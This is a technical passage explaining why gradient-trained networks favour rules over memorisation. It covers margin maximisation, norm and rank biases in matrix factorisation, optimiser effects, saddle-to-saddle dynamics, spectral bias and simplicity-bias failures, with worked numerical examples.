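Preferring a small norm helps a model on new inputs only if memorising takes more weight than following the rule. Suppose a linear model is trained on n inputs, each with the correct answer, +1 or −1, in its first position and a marker of size s in a position that no other input uses. A model that follows the rule needs a single weight of 1. A model that acts as a lookup table puts no weight on the first position and needs a weight of size 1/s for each marker, so its squared weights sum to n/s², compared with 1 for the rule.

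With n = 100 examples and markers of size s = 1, the rule has a squared norm of 1 and the lookup table has a squared norm of 100. Gradient descent from zero ends at a mixture of the two, with a weight of n/(n + s²), or about 0.99, on the first position. A new input has a marker that wasn't in the training data, so the output is about 0.99 times the correct answer.

With four examples and markers of size 10, the lookup table has a squared norm of only 0.04. The weight on the first position ends at 0.038, so the output on a new input is about 4% of the correct value. A preference for small norms therefore favours the rule when many examples share it, because one weight then replaces many, and favours memorising when there are few examples and each has a strong distinguishing mark.

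### Linear classifiers

With cross-entropy loss, what matters is the direction in which the weights grow. For a linear classifier, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) determined this direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They considered two classes, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). If some choice of weights classifies every example correctly and the step size is small enough, then from any starting point

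w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps and ŵ is the smallest-norm vector that satisfies yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The direction of the weights therefore tends to that of ŵ. Among all boundaries through the origin that separate the classes, this one lies farthest from the nearest training example. The hard-margin support vector machine, an older method, searches for the same boundary directly.

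This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Late in training, an example with score m = y w·x pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the lower-scoring one pulls 7.4 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the lower-scoring example pulls 55 times as hard. In the limit, only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights become a combination of those examples, which is the condition for the widest margin. The starting weights don't affect this limit because the weights grow until their starting values are negligible by comparison.

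Convergence is very slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest this is why continuing to train long after the training error reaches zero can help. Because convergence is so slow, a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of the widest margin.

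### Networks with several layers

Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to neural networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. A ReLU network without offsets has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Its normalised margin is

min over i of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / |θ|^L.

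The theorem applies once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the actual normalised margin tends to zero. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising |θ|² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example. The best solution must satisfy the first-order conditions that define a stationary point, but other points can satisfy them too, just as a gradient can be zero at a saddle point. Every stationary point is the best solution for a linear classifier, but not always for a network.

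Training can get stuck even in a network with only two ReLU units. Suppose the training examples are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. One unit starts with incoming weights (0, −1). It outputs zero on both examples, so it has no gradient and never changes. The other starts at (0, 1) and, by symmetry, stays on the vertical axis and fits both examples by itself. It needs squared weights that sum to 8 to output 1 on each example, whereas two units that each point towards a different example need only 3.88. The direction that training reaches is not even a local optimum, because tilting the active unit slightly and adding a small contribution from the inactive one lowers the total.

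In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) worked out when the stationary point is the best solution. For fully connected two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a dataset on which gradient flow from random weights has a positive probability of ending at a point that is not a local optimum. The table gives their results for two layers. Linear units output their weighted sum unchanged.

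| Two-layer network | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | best solution | may not be a local optimum |
| Some connections missing | may not be a local optimum | may not be a local optimum |
| Some connections missing, no unit ends with all-zero weights | best solution | may not be a local optimum |
| Some connections missing, every unit has a non-zero input on every example | best solution | local optimum, not always the best |
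| Shared weights, as in convolutional networks, with the same condition on inputs | may not be a local optimum | may not be a local optimum |

The proved guarantee is therefore weak for the networks that people use in practice. Poggio and colleagues add that a deep network has several margin maximisers, which can differ in test performance, and that the path of training determines which one it reaches. The theorem also assumes that the network already fits the training data. If it does so by memorising, the theorem implies that its smoothed margin will not shrink, but not that the network will ever switch to the rule.

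The margin grows in practice. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising slowly. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with offsets, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The widest margin for modular addition

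For addition modulo 31, we can compare the norms of a lookup table and the circle algorithm directly. The calculation is easiest for a network whose hidden units square their input. Unit k adds a weight uₖ(a) for the first number to a weight vₖ(b) for the second and squares the sum. The score of each candidate answer c is then

Σₖ wₖ(c) (uₖ(a) + vₖ(b))².

The lookup table can use two units for each training pair. One has weight s for the pair's first number, its second number and its correct answer. The other has weight s for the first number and −s for both the second number and the answer. Their contributions cancel unless both numbers match, in which case the correct answer scores 4s³ and every other answer scores 0. For the correct answer to lead by 1, s must be 0.63, so the squared weights for each pair add up to 2.38. The total for the 577 training pairs is 1,374.

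The circle algorithm can use all 15 frequencies, with six units for each. The weights of each unit are cosines of a, b and c with height s. If the six units have suitable phases, all terms cancel except 3s³ cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle step for that frequency. The correct answer's total score across all frequencies is then 46.5s³ higher than any other answer's. A margin of 1 now requires s = 0.278, which makes the squared weights sum to 324.

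The circle algorithm gets all 961 pairs right with that norm, however many of them are in the training set. The lookup table's norm grows with every training pair and is smaller than the circle algorithm's only below about 136 pairs. Versions of either design with smaller norms may exist, so the exact crossover is not important. But the calculation shows why the preferred solution can depend on the amount of data.

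Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) went further in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* by proving that maximising the margin is enough to make simplified networks use Fourier features for modular addition. These features are the cosines of the circle algorithm. For other group operations, such as composing permutations, the features correspond to irreducible representations, which generalise these cosines. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found when they analysed trained networks.

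This is the strongest result for the margin view on a problem with a known rule, but it leaves gaps. Training may stop at a stationary point with a narrower margin, as it did in the two-unit example. The margin is measured over the whole addition table with no pairs held out, so it cannot show whether a lookup table would fail on new pairs. A theorem about memorisation has to measure the margin on part of the table, where the lookup table has fewer pairs to store. The widest margin also does not explain how the cosines arise during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) described this as an open theoretical question and proposed that the cosines appear one at a time.

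### Two norms for the 2×2 table

In the 2×2 table with three known entries of 1, the choice of parameters determines which norm gradient descent keeps small. Training the entries directly leaves the missing entry, x, at 0. As in least squares, this solution has the smallest sum of squared entries, 3 + x².

When the table is a product AB, the cost of a solution depends on the factors. For a given table, the smallest possible sum of squared weights in A and B is twice the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. The 2×2 case has a short formula. The squares of the two singular values σ₁ and σ₂ add up to the sum of squared entries, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, so

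(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|.

The nuclear norm is therefore √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1, which decreases as x increases, and 1 + x for x above 1, which increases. Its minimum is at x = 1, the structured completion.

| Missing entry x | Sum of squared entries | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 |

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent on the factors always finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small and the weights start close to zero. In their experiments on 50×50 matrices of rank 2, gradient descent recovered the hidden matrix from 300 measurements, even when the factors were large enough to represent a matrix of any rank. With only 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but training still favoured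 solutions with a low nuclear norm.

They proved the conjecture only for the case where the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A special case of the proof applies to the earlier equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. If we write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂, the gradient for each u is proportional to its size, so each u grows multiplicatively. If both weights start at α, then at every later moment w₁ = αq and w₂ = αq² for some common factor q. Training stops when the equation holds.

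| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

As the starting weights shrink, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. Gradient descent applied directly to w₁ and w₂ reached (1, 2) with the same data and loss, so only the parameterisation differs. The preference for a small sum of absolute values is strong only when the starting weights are tiny.

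### Where the nuclear norm fails

The conjecture turned out to be false for table completion, where the measurements generally do not commute. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested it on 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When they revealed many entries, gradient descent on the factors approached the smallest nuclear norm. With that many entries, the lowest-rank completion usually has the smallest nuclear norm too, so it was unclear which of the two gradient descent favoured. With fewer entries, it found solutions whose nuclear norm was above the minimum but whose effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter, was lower. This effect was stronger for products of three or more matrices than for products of two, and the longer products also recovered the hidden matrix more accurately.

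*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) uses a 4×4 example to show that gradient flow does not always minimise the nuclear norm when completing a symmetric table written as a matrix times its own transpose. The known entries are 1s and 100s. One completion has rank 2, a nuclear norm of 400 and no entry above 100. Another has rank 1, but its nuclear norm is 20,002 and some of its entries are 10,000. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the rank-1 completion.

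The earlier 2×2 table, with 1s beside the gap and 0 opposite it, is an even more extreme case. Razin and Cohen proved that if the factors start out balanced, with matching sizes, the determinant of their product never changes sign during training. For random starts, it is positive half the time. If x is the value in the gap, an exact fit has a determinant of x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so a run that starts with a positive determinant can never reach it. The run can only approach the fit, with a small positive number ε where the 0 should be, and keeping the determinant positive then requires x to be larger than about 1/ε. As the loss goes to zero, x grows without limit, and so does every norm of the table.

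The same argument applies when the known entry opposite the gap is not 0. If it is 0.1, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.1, but the table has rank 1 only at x = 10. Half of the runs start with a positive determinant, and in those runs any exact fit must have x of at least 10. With 1s beside the gap, the same completion minimises both the nuclear norm and the rank whenever the entry opposite the gap is 1 or more, as in the original table. Training on that table therefore cannot show whether gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm or a low rank.

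Razin and Cohen suggest thinking of the preference as one for low rank. They found a similar tendency in tensor factorisation, which extends matrix factorisation to arrays with more dimensions and corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. Their argument is convincing for small starting weights, but rank is defined for matrices and tensors, and an ordinary ReLU network has no single matrix whose rank we could measure.

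### Preferences that no fixed penalty describes

In least squares, training ends at the exact fit nearest its start, so a single penalty, the distance from the start, describes the solution for every dataset. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* that for some networks with a single hidden unit, no single penalty does this, however complicated. The norm view therefore can't be rescued for those networks by replacing the norm with another penalty that is the same for every dataset.

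Zhang, Xu and colleagues' main argument uses two datasets and two settings of the weights, A and B, each of which fits both datasets exactly. Suppose that training from the same start ends at A on one dataset and at B on the other. If training always picked the exact fit with the lowest penalty, A's penalty would have to be both lower and higher than B's, which is impossible. They gave a recipe for building networks and datasets where training behaves this way, including a network with the common sigmoid unit.

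The proof rules out an exact description, but gradient descent could still have an approximate preference for small norms. The proof does show that the training data can affect the outcome in two ways, by determining which solutions fit and by influencing the path gradient descent takes to one of them.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for nonlinear networks that resembles the least-squares theorem. The networks add up the squares of their hidden units' inputs, and were trained on answers from a smaller teacher network of the same kind. In the limit of many inputs and small steps, SGD that used each example once converged to the zero-error solution nearest its starting point. A quantity that stays constant throughout training determines this endpoint.

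But all the zero-error solutions in this problem compute the same function. The network's output depends on its weight matrix W only through the product WᵀW, and rotating the hidden units leaves that product unchanged. With six hidden units in the network and three in the teacher, these solutions form a 12-dimensional surface. Each example is also new, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. The theorem shows which version of the structured solution training finds, but the problem has no memorising solution for training to avoid.

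Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) examined similar networks with a finite training set in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. They added a penalty on the squared weights, which for these networks is the same as a penalty on the nuclear norm of WᵀW. Using simplifying assumptions that they checked numerically, they derived a formula for how many examples the network needs to recover the teacher perfectly as the penalty shrinks towards zero, given the widths of both. For training with no penalty, the case that implicit regularisation has to explain, they conjectured a formula and supported it with numerical evidence.

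### Adam and Muon

Most large networks are not trained by plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that switching to an adaptive method such as Adam changes the implicit preference, though they do not prove what it becomes. A simplified version of Adam suggests an answer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Without the averaging, only the gradient's sign remains, so every weight moves by the same amount. On the single example with input (1, 2) and answer 5, the three update rules reach three different fits.

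| Update rule | Final weights | What it minimises among exact fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squares |
| Steepest coordinate only | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute values |
| Sign of the gradient | (1.67, 1.67) | largest weight |

With a classification loss and label +1, the weights grow without limit in the same three directions, and each direction has the widest margin relative to its own norm. For coordinate descent, this holds well beyond one example. Soudry and colleagues cite a proof that, with small enough steps and an exponential loss, coordinate descent converges to the widest margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

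Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradient over time, then adjusts the average so that all its singular values are roughly equal. Suppose the two weights in the example are the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix. Gradient descent from zero then ends with singular values of 1 and 2. Muon without the averaging ends with both singular values at 1.67, which keeps the largest singular value as small as an exact fit allows. Within a single matrix, this bias pushes the solution away from low rank.

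These calculations are exact for one example and a single layer. With many examples, the averages mix gradients from different moments, and in a deep network, a preference about each layer's weights may not carry over to the function the whole network computes. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A classifier's gradients shrink towards zero as training goes on, and once they are much smaller than this constant, the division no longer evens them out. The update is then proportional to the averaged gradient, much as in ordinary gradient descent, so the margin Adam favours can depend on how long training lasts.

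## The view that simple solutions are learned first

The norm and margin theorems describe where training ends. Another explanation of why networks avoid memorising is that they learn simple functions before complex ones, and that training stops at the first function that fits all the data.

### The argument and its conditions

The argument has four steps.

1. Training starts from small weights, where the network outputs almost the same value for every input. From there it passes through functions of increasing complexity.
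2. The rule behind the data is simpler than any lookup table that fits them, so the network reaches the rule first.
3. The rule fits every training example. Errors on the training examples drive all learning, so learning stops.
4. More complex fits, including the memorising ones, would have come later, and training never reaches them.

Step 1 needs a mechanism that makes simple functions quicker to learn. Step 2 is an assumption about the data, and it fails for random labels, where the network has to keep training until it has memorised them. The order can also be reversed, as in grokking, where the network memorises the training data before it learns the simpler solution.

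Step 3 holds exactly for squared loss and clean labels, because each example then contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error. With cross-entropy loss, the error never reaches zero, so the function can keep changing slowly. If some labels are wrong, the rule does not fit them, and the remaining errors push the network towards memorising those examples. Step 4 requires that nothing else moves the weights after the fit. The noise in SGD disappears once every example has zero error, but weight decay continues to move the weights.

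### Narrow networks inside wide ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a mechanism for step 1. Here, a function is simple if a network with few units can compute it. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text).

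Suppose we train a network with one hidden unit until its gradient is zero. It probably fits the data badly. We can then build a network of 1,000 units by adding 999 units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The wide network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. For each added unit, the gradient of an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, and the gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight. Both the output and the outgoing weight are zero. The added units can instead be copies of the original unit, provided its outgoing weight is divided among all 1,000.

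Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that every fixed point of a narrow network, meaning a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, reappears as a fixed point in every wider network of the same kind. In the wider network it is usually a saddle point, because using another unit would lower the loss.

A wide network can also behave like a narrow one during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and in linear networks any linear dependence among the units' weights persists. Each of these constraints lowers the effective number of units by one. The weight settings that satisfy a given set of constraints form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow never leaves once on it.

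Saddle-to-saddle dynamics combines these two facts. A network with tiny weights starts near the saddle where it has no effective units. If it leaves along a surface where it acts as a one-unit network, it approaches a one-unit solution, which is another saddle, and the loss levels off. Eventually the network leaves that surface and gains a second effective unit, and the loss drops quickly to the next plateau. Each stage raises the rank of the learned map in linear networks and adds kinks to the learned function in ReLU networks.

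The surfaces only make such a path possible. A network with random starting weights is never exactly on one of them, so something must keep it close to one.

### How fast each direction grows

In a two-layer linear network, differences in growth rate keep it close. The network multiplies its input by a product AB of two weight matrices. While the weights are tiny, the output is nearly zero and the errors are almost equal to the correct answers. With squared loss, the weights then follow

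dA/dt = MBᵀ, dB/dt = AᵀM,

where M is a fixed matrix that measures how strongly each part of the answer varies with each part of the input. M splits into independent directions, each with a singular value s₁, s₂ and so on, in decreasing order. Along direction k, the weights grow as e^(sₖt).

If all weights start at a scale of about ε, the first direction reaches size 1 at time t = ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the second has grown to about

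ε × e^(s₂t) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove this order-of-magnitude result for random Gaussian starting weights. If s₂ is smaller than s₁ and the starting weights are small enough, the second direction is still negligible when the first is fully grown. The weights are then almost rank one, so the network is close to the surface where it has one effective unit. If s₂ equals s₁, the exponent is zero and both directions grow together. An optimiser such as Muon, which moves all directions at similar speeds, also weakens this separation.

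### The 2×2 table from small weights

The same equations describe early training when the 2×2 table with three known entries of 1 is written as a product AB. The missing entry contributes nothing to the error, so M has 1 in the three known positions and 0 in the missing one. Its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618, so the exponent is 0.618.

| Starting scale | Second direction when the first reaches 1 |
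|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 |
| 0.01 | about 0.058 |
| 0.001 | about 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | about 0.0034 |

When training starts from 0.001, the first direction adds to the four entries in the proportions 0.72, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.28, with 0.28 going to the gap, so the missing entry rises along with the known ones. The remaining errors in the known entries change the direction until all three entries equal 1. The second direction is still small at that point, so the table is nearly rank one and the gap holds a value close to 1. The second direction then stops growing because there are no errors left.

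The lookup table, which has 0 in the gap, is the matrix M itself. The network would need both directions at full strength to produce it, but it fits the data before the second direction has had time to grow.

With a starting value of 0.1, the second direction has already reached 0.24 when the first matures, so the result need not be close to rank one. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, larger starting weights likewise led to completions of higher rank. Razin and Cohen's table, with known entries of 1, 1 and 0, behaves differently because both singular values of its M are 1, so neither direction grows faster than the other.

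### Networks in which one unit outgrows the others

Small differences between units can also make a network learn in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham show this for networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights, which include a simplified form of attention. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If v starts at 0.001 in one unit and 0.0009 in another, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, at t = 999. If growth were proportional to size, as in a linear network, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

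The published version, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), adds that the two mechanisms lead to different kinds of simple solution. Separation caused by the data gives low-rank weights, with many units pointing in a few directions, while separation caused by the starting weights gives sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero.

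The theory predicts how the plateaus should respond to changes in training, and simulations agreed:

- Adding units hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks but shortened the plateaus of simplified attention, where more units mean smaller gaps between their starting weights.
- Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened those in attention.
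- Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

The theorems about fixed points and invariant manifolds apply to deep networks, but the analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. For deeper networks, Zhang, Saxe and Latham offer simulations and a conjecture. They also identify tanh networks as an exception. A tanh unit is nearly linear when its weights are small, so a tanh network starts by developing rank-one weights. But when tanh units have proportional weights, those weights don't stay proportional, so nothing guides the network to a one-unit solution.

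The theory does not guarantee that a function with few effective units follows the rule. The 2×2 table is a favourable case because its rule is low rank, and a factorised model learns low-rank solutions first.

### Low frequencies before high ones

Networks may also learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. A function has a high frequency if its output rises and falls rapidly as the input changes. A lookup table for random labels usually needs high frequencies, because neighbouring examples can have different labels.

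*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks to fit a sum of waves with ten different frequencies. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. Small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones, which suggests that the high frequencies depend on finely tuned weights.

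Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain why simpler functions are learned first using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. They prove that the network learns each of the kernel's eigenfunctions independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother functions are easier to learn. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that the time needed to learn a function grows as the square of its frequency, so a wave of frequency 10 takes about 100 times as long as a wave of frequency 1. If a low-frequency function fits the data, the network therefore learns it before a high-frequency one.

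The fixed-kernel analysis suits very wide networks, whose weights move little during training, and it doesn't require saddle points or plateaus. The 2019 analysis also shows that architecture matters. Two-layer networks without offsets can't represent odd frequencies above the lowest, while networks with offsets learn them about as quickly as even frequencies.

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks trained with quasi-Newton methods, like those trained with gradient descent, learn low frequencies before high ones. This order is a handicap for networks that solve physical equations, because the solutions often combine a wide range of frequencies.

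On photographs, the link between low frequency and good performance is less direct. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found a low-frequency bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. A good classifier has to be smooth in some places and change quickly in others, so its average frequency is weak evidence of whether it has memorised its training data.

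### Examples that pull in the same direction

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) bases an explanation of generalisation on the fact that the full gradient is the average of the gradients from individual examples. Examples that share a pattern push some of the weights in the same direction, so their contributions add up, while changes that help only one example are not reinforced in this way.

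Suppose each of 100 examples has a gradient of size 1 in a direction they all share and of size 1 in a direction of its own. The average gradient has size 1 in the shared direction and 0.01 in each individual direction, so the shared weight changes 100 times as fast. As the shared weight grows, the error on every example shrinks, and so do the gradients that change the individual weights. Gradient descent favours the rule in the earlier linear model with a marker for each example for the same reason. With random labels, the shared component largely disappears, and the network can fit the examples only through the individual directions.

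*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a small example of this kind and argues that this explanation is more direct than the one based on the smallest norm. It also proposes replacing the average gradient in each direction with the median. Most training examples have a gradient of zero in any private direction, so the median there is zero and the model can't memorise. In the paper's small example, this change eliminated the gap between training and test performance for both the structured and the random data.

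The alignment of gradients changes during training, though. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes how a few difficult examples dominate the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. It also quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski, whose later measurements supported a link between alignment and generalisation, though they added that "this connection is complicated". The account is most convincing early in training, when most examples still have large errors.

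### What networks learn early in training

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) gave early evidence that networks learn patterns before they memorise. The researchers trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks fitted most of the training set, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. To track the complexity of the learned function, the researchers counted how many images the network would classify differently after a tiny change, a sign of a nearby decision boundary. This count rose during training and was higher for noisier data.

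They also trained 100 networks from different random starts for a single pass through the data. Many real images were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, so some fitted the patterns learned early better than others. With images of pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the networks stored each example separately, there would be no reason for the same real images to be easy every time.

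Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They measured the information that the network's prediction gives about the correct label, and subtracted whatever it still adds once the linear classifier's prediction is known. In a task that separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance when the network had just matched the best linear classifier. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31%, so the network was learning something close to a linear function rather than an arbitrary function of similar accuracy.

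The pattern continued beyond linear functions. An 18-layer network passed through stages that were largely explained by classifiers with two, four and six layers, although the later stages were less distinct. When the 18-layer network matched the six-layer classifier, that classifier explained 72% of the larger network's performance, compared with 40% for an equally informative random classifier.

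Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the network kept what it had learned early, even when training continued until it fitted every example. This helps with noisy labels, where step 3 of the argument fails. They study a linear model whose inputs have one coordinate that usually matches the label and a marker that is almost always unique. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, they prove that SGD from a suitable start fits every label, yet its accuracy on new inputs approaches 1 − p, the best that the informative coordinate allows. With 100 examples, p = 0.1 and weights that start at zero, the informative coordinate ends with a weight of about 0.79. The model memorises the exceptions using markers that new inputs don't have, so this doesn't reduce its accuracy on them. If the starting weights on the markers are large, they can affect predictions on new inputs, and the guarantee no longer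 applies.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. The simplest are the averages of individual pixels, followed by the covariances between pairs of pixels. They trained modern image classifiers on ordinary images. In one test, they edited images of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of a second class. On CIFAR-10, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these images to the second class after 1,024 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, the share had often dropped below 10%, so the networks had come to rely on more complex properties.

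This is compatible with the finding that networks keep their early solutions. Nakkiran and colleagues used ordinary images, where simple and complex cues usually agree, while Belrose and colleagues made the cues disagree. A network can keep the correct answers it learned from a simple cue and still stop relying on that cue alone.

Language models learn in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues tested saved versions of the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of adjacent pairs. The models became good at predicting the single-token text first, then the paired text. Both abilities peaked within the first few hundred training steps and then declined. Larger models later improved on these texts again, probably because they had learned to pick up patterns from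 earlier in the same text.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to larger groups of tokens. They trained a transformer to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They then tested it on imitations of the collection that preserved interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens.

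| Largest interaction in the test text | When the transformer stopped improving |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A smaller transformer that predicted the next token learned in the same order, and the low-order interactions levelled off within 500 steps. The main uncertainty is how faithful the imitations are, because Rende and colleagues could not rule out leftover correlations from the sampling method.

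These studies strongly support step 1 for images and text, but their support for steps 3 and 4 is much weaker. Photographs and stories have no known simple rule that removes all the error, so the networks kept moving to more complex functions throughout training. Where labels were wrong, the networks eventually memorised them. The clearest cases of training that stops at the first fit are small problems such as the 2×2 table.

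### When the first fit is simple and wrong

Learning simple functions first helps only if the rule to be learned is among the simple ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks all learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had essentially no effect on their outputs, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to learn from them.

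This result also counts against the margin view, because a classifier that combines both halves could have a wider margin than one that uses only the digit. Shah and colleagues proved for a simplified dataset that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simple feature after a few training steps, even when the more complex feature separates the classes by a wider margin.

In that example the simple feature was always right. In another experiment, the simple feature could identify the class only 95% of the time. The other 49 features were perfectly reliable but harder to use, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along each of them. When the simple feature was absent, fully connected networks classified new inputs perfectly. When it was present, their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and they ignored all 49 reliable features. Their training accuracy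 was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature, even though a structured solution using the reliable features would have fitted every example.

The order of learning can explain this. Once the network gets 95% of the examples right using the simple feature, only the other 5% still have large errors. Most examples therefore no longer push the network to learn the reliable features, even though those features would help with every example. The same mechanism that prevents memorisation in the case of the 2×2 table keeps the network from finding the rule here.

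*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity to examine the problem. Parity asks whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd. It is a demanding test because changing any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer. When parity was the only feature, both a fully connected network and a transformer learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. With less data, the networks could memorise instead. A transformer trained on 2,400 examples of an 18-bit parity reached 99.3% accuracy on the training set and 53.7% on new inputs.

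Paren then added five short parities that each matched the label only 60% of the time to one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9% of the training set but had trouble using the reliable parity once it was 10 bits or longer. When the weak parities had only two bits each, the trouble began once the reliable parity reached 14 bits. If the weak parities err independently, a majority vote among the five is right about 68% of the time, so the networks must have memorised much of the rest. The weak parities may not explain the whole effect, because adding them also lengthens the input, which makes the reliable parity harder to find. When every training step used new examples, which made memorising impossible, the fully connected network improved, but the transformer often did worse.

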